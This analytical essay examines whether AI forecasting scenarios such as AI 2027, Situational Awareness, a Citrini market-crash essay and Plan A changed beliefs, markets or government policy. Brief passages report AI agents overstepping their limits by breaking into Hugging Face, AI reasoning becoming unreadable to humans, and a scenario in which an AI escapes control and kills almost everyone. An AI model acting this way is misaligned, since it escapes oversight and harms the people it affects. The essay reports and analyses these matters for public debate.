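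Steve Newman raised a more serious objection. In the scenario's takeoff forecast, AI eventually speeds up research by a factor of 250. Newman argued that this would require nearly every part of the work to speed up, because if just 1% continued at human speed, research could go at most 100 times faster. The authors endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI better than the best researchers at everything would leave no tasks at human speed. His reply leaves the dispute over computing power unresolved, since he conceded that a shortage of it for experiments could still be a very important limit.

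Other critics objected to how the scenario was presented. In her introduction to *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun describes two writers who thought the scenario used its authors' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable. She also cites titotal's view that it created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors in its model. Readers can mistake guesses for measurements when they are presented with charts and calculations, especially if they don't read the supplements.

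Before titotal, another critic had complained that the accelerating curve would soon reach AGI even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". In a post on the group's blog, the authors admitted that they had built the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" that didn't work for arbitrary starting points. They said their views rested more on their other method, benchmarks and gaps, and promised to make the importance of the acceleration clearer. The reply was candid, but it appeared weeks after most of the first million visitors had seen the scenario.

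Kokotajlo told Sun that some people think the authors are more confident than they are, though he believed most don't. He proposed writing more scenarios so that readers would see a tree of possible futures instead of a single path. Sun suggested using the website to keep a running display of evidence that had changed the authors' minds. Her idea would reach the people most likely to be misled, since many readers of a famous scenario will never look for a second one.

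The whole genre also has opponents. In a June Gizmodo article, *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Pearl (2026) urged readers to treat such stories as "lies first and foremost". Pearl had written a book of hypothetical disasters and told readers not to base decisions on it, but some asked for advice anyway. Their response is good reason to doubt that disclaimers prevent misunderstanding. This concern applies best to *Europe 2031*, which says it isn't a prediction. *AI 2027* is a prediction, so readers who take it as one are correct, even if they overestimate its certainty. Pearl's article also introduced three scenarios to readers, some of whom had probably never heard of them.

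### Too few cases

The successful scenarios had several advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. *AI 2027* had a former OpenAI researcher, a good earlier forecast, a near date, a dramatic story, a popular writer and an attractive website. *Europe 2031* deliberately copied several of these, so its success isn't an independent test of each one.

Chance makes it harder to tell why a scenario reached a large audience, just as it makes it harder to judge forecasters by their record. Suppose one of 20 equally good essays about AI becomes widely read because an influential person happens to share it early. If that essay has a year in its title, commentators may credit the year for its success, even though the other 19 might have had one too.

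An experiment could separate some of the causes of a scenario's popularity. Researchers could give randomly chosen readers the same forecast as a story or as a report, with or without the author's credentials, and record how many finish it, believe it and share it. This would measure how the story format and the credentials affect individual readers, but not how people in a large audience are influenced by seeing what others are reading.

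## What influence on decisions can be shown

A scenario can have millions of readers without changing any law or investment. It normally affects a decision only if someone reads it, changes a belief because of it, puts the matter on an agenda, and then decides differently. Showing that a scenario influenced a decision requires separate evidence for each of these steps.

| Stage | Evidence that would show it | What people could mistake for it |
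|---|---|---|
| Reading | The person says so, or repeats a detail found only in that scenario | An admirer's claim that officials are reading it |
| Changed belief | A record of the person's views before and after reading | A view the person already held |
| Agenda | A hearing, bill or briefing paper that draws on the scenario | A hearing on the same subject that some other event prompted |
| Different decision | Documents or testimony about what the person would otherwise have done | A decision that happens to match the scenario's advice |

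Suppose a minister reads a forecast in April that AI will soon be able to shut down power stations, and orders a security review in June. The timing suggests that the forecast influenced her, but if her officials had already drafted the order in March, she would probably have signed it even if she hadn't read the forecast.

People can also skip stages. The minister might act on an adviser's summary without reading the scenario, and a trader might sell shares without believing a gloomy story, because they expect others who have read it to sell.

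### What Vance said about *AI 2027*

The best-known evidence that a scenario reached a senior official comes from May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance for his podcast. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he hadn't listened to that episode (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). He didn't name the paper, but the previous guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had questioned about superintelligence (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance volunteered the remark, so there is little reason to doubt that he had read at least part of *AI 2027*.

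It is much harder to show that the scenario changed his mind. Earlier in the conversation, Vance was optimistic about jobs. He said there were more bank tellers now than when cash machines arrived, and that AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn better wages. Vance agreed when Douthat remarked that his optimism assumed fairly slow change. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within three years, so he evidently hadn't adopted its timeline.

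Vance was more worried about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, bank accounts that are no longer secure, and AI that disrupts communications from space. He then said he was worried about "this stuff" and mentioned the paper. Over a year later, the Croatian news site tportal reported in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* that Vance had read *AI 2027* and was seriously worried by it all. That goes a little further than the transcript, in which he lists his worries before mentioning the paper and doesn't include an AI takeover among them.

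Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China carried on, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the pope would help.

This answer is weak evidence that *AI 2027* gave Vance the idea of an arms race, because Douthat had mentioned one in his question and American officials had talked about it for years. Some people still take the answer as proof that Vance read the scenario as a warning about China. He feared an AI that serves Beijing, whereas in the race ending neither government controls the AI that kills almost everyone. If he had accepted that part of the story, he might have asked whether China could control its own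 AI.

Others find the answer encouraging, because Vance accepted that AI might escape control and didn't rule out a pause. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. "I don't know" is a softer position. The scenario may have influenced him, or he may have found it easier to express doubt in a long conversation with a fellow Catholic than in a speech to foreign governments.

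The two readings are compatible, since someone can fear losing control of AI and fear a Chinese lead even more. The committee in *AI 2027* faces much the same dilemma over Agent-4. The interview shows that in May 2025 Vance regarded China as the main obstacle to a pause, but it does not show where he got that belief.

### What the government did next

In the months that followed, there was no sign that Vance's reading had changed policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a race for global dominance. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended an order meant to block state AI rules, and told the House of Representatives that the United States was resisting global AI governance at the United Nations and the G7 (Lima-Strong 2026, in *Transcript*).

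Members of Congress also got their stories about rogue AI from sources other than scenario forecasts. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to show what might happen if artificial general intelligence escaped human control (U.S. Congress, 2025). Although he was evidently worried about rogue AI, the bill he announced at the same hearing would ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

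The administration's tone changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of what followed. A White House briefing increased Vance's concern, and in April he warned the heads of the leading AI companies about cyberattacks that local governments could not defend against. Officials asked Anthropic to hold back wider access to Mythos and considered an executive order to set up formal oversight of the most advanced models.

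The briefing and the model explain this response better than *AI 2027*, which Vance had read roughly a year earlier. The scenario might have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, since officials in it also become alarmed when they learn how well an AI can hack. Showing this would require notes from the briefing or an account from Vance. The concern was not new to him, since he had told Douthat in 2025 that cybersecurity might soon disappear.

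Vance's views were also still distinct from government policy. In June, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he told a Christian podcaster about the "dark energy" he saw around some uses of AI, while the administration was promoting deregulation and data centres. When a reporter asked Trump in September whether he feared that AI could cause human extinction, he said no and that his concern was failing to "win AI". Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe the government's approach up to then as the lightest possible.

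There is therefore strong evidence that *AI 2027* was read and some evidence that it changed beliefs. The policy record gives no good reason to think that Vance's reading of it led the government to decide anything differently.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counted 32 recommendations, six of them on technological competition with China. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what many authors call superintelligence.

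Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published five months before the commission's proposal, had predicted a government AGI project and compared the moment to the early days of the atomic bomb. Ivanka Trump had shared the essays online. Within hours of the proposal's release, some people who oppose an AI race blamed the essays for it.

The essays could have influenced the recommendation, since five months was plenty of time for the commissioners to read them and revise it. But the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Sam Altman had reportedly made the same comparison to American officials in 2017, so the commissioners could have picked it up in many places. The Manhattan Project is also the obvious example for anyone who wants a government to spend heavily on a weapon quickly.

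The commissioners gave their own reasons. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to move first, citing the space race and the Apollo programme. He said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power.

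These are close to Aschenbrenner's arguments, but they are also standard arguments about any important technology. A footnote citing his essays in the commission's report would show that someone there had used them. Showing that the essays made a difference would require more evidence, such as an early draft without the proposal or a commissioner who remembered changing their mind. Without such evidence, the claimed link is based on timing and resemblance.

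A congressional advisory commission put the proposal first on its list of recommendations to Congress. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for it "threadbare" on the day it came out. The commission can't spend money on its own, and nearly two years later private companies were still building the most advanced American AI. Even if Aschenbrenner inspired the whole recommendation, his influence would so far be limited to the advice Congress received.

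### Money behind the essays

Aschenbrenner's investment fund of more than $1.5 billion is better evidence that people acted on his views. Its investors chose to entrust money to a manager who was known mainly for the *Situational Awareness* essays, and the fund buys what someone who agreed with the essays would buy.

That doesn't show how much the essays changed. Some clients might have invested in AI through another fund if he had never written the essays. The fund's assets may also include profits, so clients may have put in less than $1.5 billion. When a fund buys existing shares in a chip company, the money goes to the seller, and the company gets nothing directly.

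The fund is also small next to the industry it invests in. Even if American companies spent only $200 billion a year on data centres, and the whole fund went into building them, it would cover less than 1% of one year's spending. The essays probably directed some private money towards AI, but there is no sign that the boom depended on them.

### Citrini's crisis

Investors can act on a scenario much faster than governments can. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published its scenario about AI and the economy, and the American stock market fell the next day.

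*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) is written as a look back from June 2028. In the scenario, AI has turned out to be as capable as its supporters hoped. Companies use AI agents to replace large numbers of office workers, who then spend less. Businesses that lose sales cut costs by replacing more people, which reduces spending further. Judging by the headings listed by Askwho Casts AI, which made an audio version, the damage spreads from a single sector to the whole financial system through a "Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets".

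In the scenario, software and payment companies suffer, and the mortgage market gets into trouble. A mortgage that looked safe because the borrower had a well-paid office job can look much less safe once AI can do that job. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from a peak of about 8,000, which would put it at about 4,960.

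The essay calls itself a scenario, not a prediction. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gives its aims as modeling a possibility that investors had neglected and leaving readers better prepared for it. Its argument does not involve China or national security. The newsletter Baseline Crypto reported that the essay had more than 22 million views on X.

### Did the essay move the market?

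On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But investors were also reacting to trade news, and fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, some from worries about cheaper Chinese competitors and others from worries that AI was a bubble.

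To test the essay's influence, it is better to compare the companies and industries it named with similar ones it left out than to look at the whole market's fall, since trade news can affect almost every company. Suppose a payment company's shares usually fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If they fall 5% on such a day, the market explains 1.2 points and something else must explain the other 3.8. If comparable companies that the essay didn't mention fell just as far, the essay is probably not the reason.

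Software shares are a difficult test of the essay's influence, because investors who already worried that AI could write programs might have sold them anyway. The shares fell after the essay appeared, and according to the introduction to an adapted version of Citrini and Shah, the essay may have helped trigger the fall. Payment companies are a better test, because fewer people had expected AI to hurt them. The Dow's larger fall is also consistent with a sell-off concentrated in a few companies, since the index covers only 30 and gives more weight to those with high share prices, but it doesn't show why investors sold.

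Even if the essay caused the entire fall in the S&P 500, that would not mean many investors believed it. If investors had previously given the scenario no chance and expected share prices to stay the same otherwise, a 1% fall would mean they now gave a 38% crash a chance of about 2.6% (1 ÷ 38). Some sellers may have thought a crash even less likely, but wanted to sell before other readers did.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within four days. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm argued the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. One such fundamental is that money saved on wages goes elsewhere in the economy. If a company replaces workers who earned $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million, the other $8 million goes to customers through lower prices, to shareholders through higher profits,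 or into new investment.

The objection weakens the scenario but doesn't refute it. If the workers would have spent $9 million of their wages, and the shareholders spend only half of the extra $8 million, then spending falls even if the AI company spends all of its $2 million. But the whole economy would shrink as Citrini describes only if this happened in many industries at once, before prices fell, new businesses hired people, or the government stepped in. The scenario has unemployment reaching 10.2% by 2028, which leaves very little time for any of that.

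The rebuttal is some evidence of influence, because a firm like Citadel Securities wouldn't usually answer a blog post that its clients were ignoring. The essay clearly got Wall Street's attention, and it probably led some people to sell. It did this without mentioning a foreign rival, which shows that a scenario doesn't need a national security argument to affect what people do. It seems to help if readers can act alone and at once. A shareholder can sell immediately, but a senator who wants a treaty with China needs the president, most of the Senate and the Chinese government to agree.

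### Plan A and Congress

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 and would like it to eventually influence governments. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI one day. He told the *Washington Post*, in remarks relayed by tportal, that he hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then. On this view, the plan can succeed by entering public debate, years before anyone adopts it.

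The AI Futures Project lists discussions with policymakers among the sources for Plan A. Those discussions show that officials influenced the plan, but not that they support it. Vance's reading of the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has become part of the publicity for Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox mention him as a reader of *AI 2027* before they describe Plan A in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

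By early October, the clearest official response to the group's work was an invitation for Kokotajlo to testify to a Senate subcommittee on homeland security, which he did on 30 September at a hearing called "Rogue AI". In his opening statement, published two days later (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He didn't name Plan A or propose a deal with China. He asked for AI companies to be much more transparent and to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to perhaps 10%.

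Transparency is also part of Plan A, whose main purpose is to slow research. But the hearing took place because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the same month the plan came out. The senators might have invited Kokotajlo even without the plan, since he used to work at OpenAI and had written *AI 2027*.

The senators disagreed about whether the United States could risk slowing down. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", because China might not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was firmer: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Vance had raised the same objection 16 months earlier. Plan A proposes a shared limit and inspections to address this objection, but Kokotajlo left them out of his short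 statement.

Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted the premise, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run free. He then asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans couldn't interpret, which is one of the turning points in *AI 2027*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, answered, "Minus 12 months." Gallego's question could have come from the scenario, but it could equally have come from Kokotajlo, who had warned in his testimony that day that AI's reasoning was becoming harder to read.

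The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their AI causes, and he returned to the idea repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's paper on scenario scrutiny had used this idea as an example of a policy that would do little to stop a company from using a misaligned AI in a race. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Several senators supported more public reporting of AI incidents. Kokotajlo and another witness, METR's president Chris Painter, had both asked for this, so if it becomes law, it could not be attributed to Kokotajlo alone.

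Legislators have other advisers too. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders lined up the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, for the briefing on 16 September. On 5 October Kokotajlo spoke remotely to the New York City Council, at a hearing with 14 panels. *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* (Dugan) reports that the council was considering protection for whistleblowers and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. Both measures are far more limited than an agreement between the United States and China, which no city could negotiate.

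### The talks with China

The United States announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China in late September, eleven weeks after Plan A's release. This is the event that looks most like a success for the plan, but no available account of the talks connects them with it, so the timing is best treated as a coincidence.

Both governments had other reasons to talk. In June, before the plan came out, China's top diplomat said that Beijing was speeding up its work on a global organisation for AI cooperation (Semafor, *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*). In the weeks before the summit, American leaders faced the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, and a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sanger and Volz looked for signs of interest in an AI agreement less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's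 visit, but found Trump talking about the state dinner.

A negotiator's memoir or a briefing paper could still show that someone used Plan A to prepare for the talks. An agreement by the two governments to move their AI chips to licensed data centres that each could inspect would also be evidence, because its resemblance to Plan A would be much harder to explain by chance than that of a decision to keep talking.
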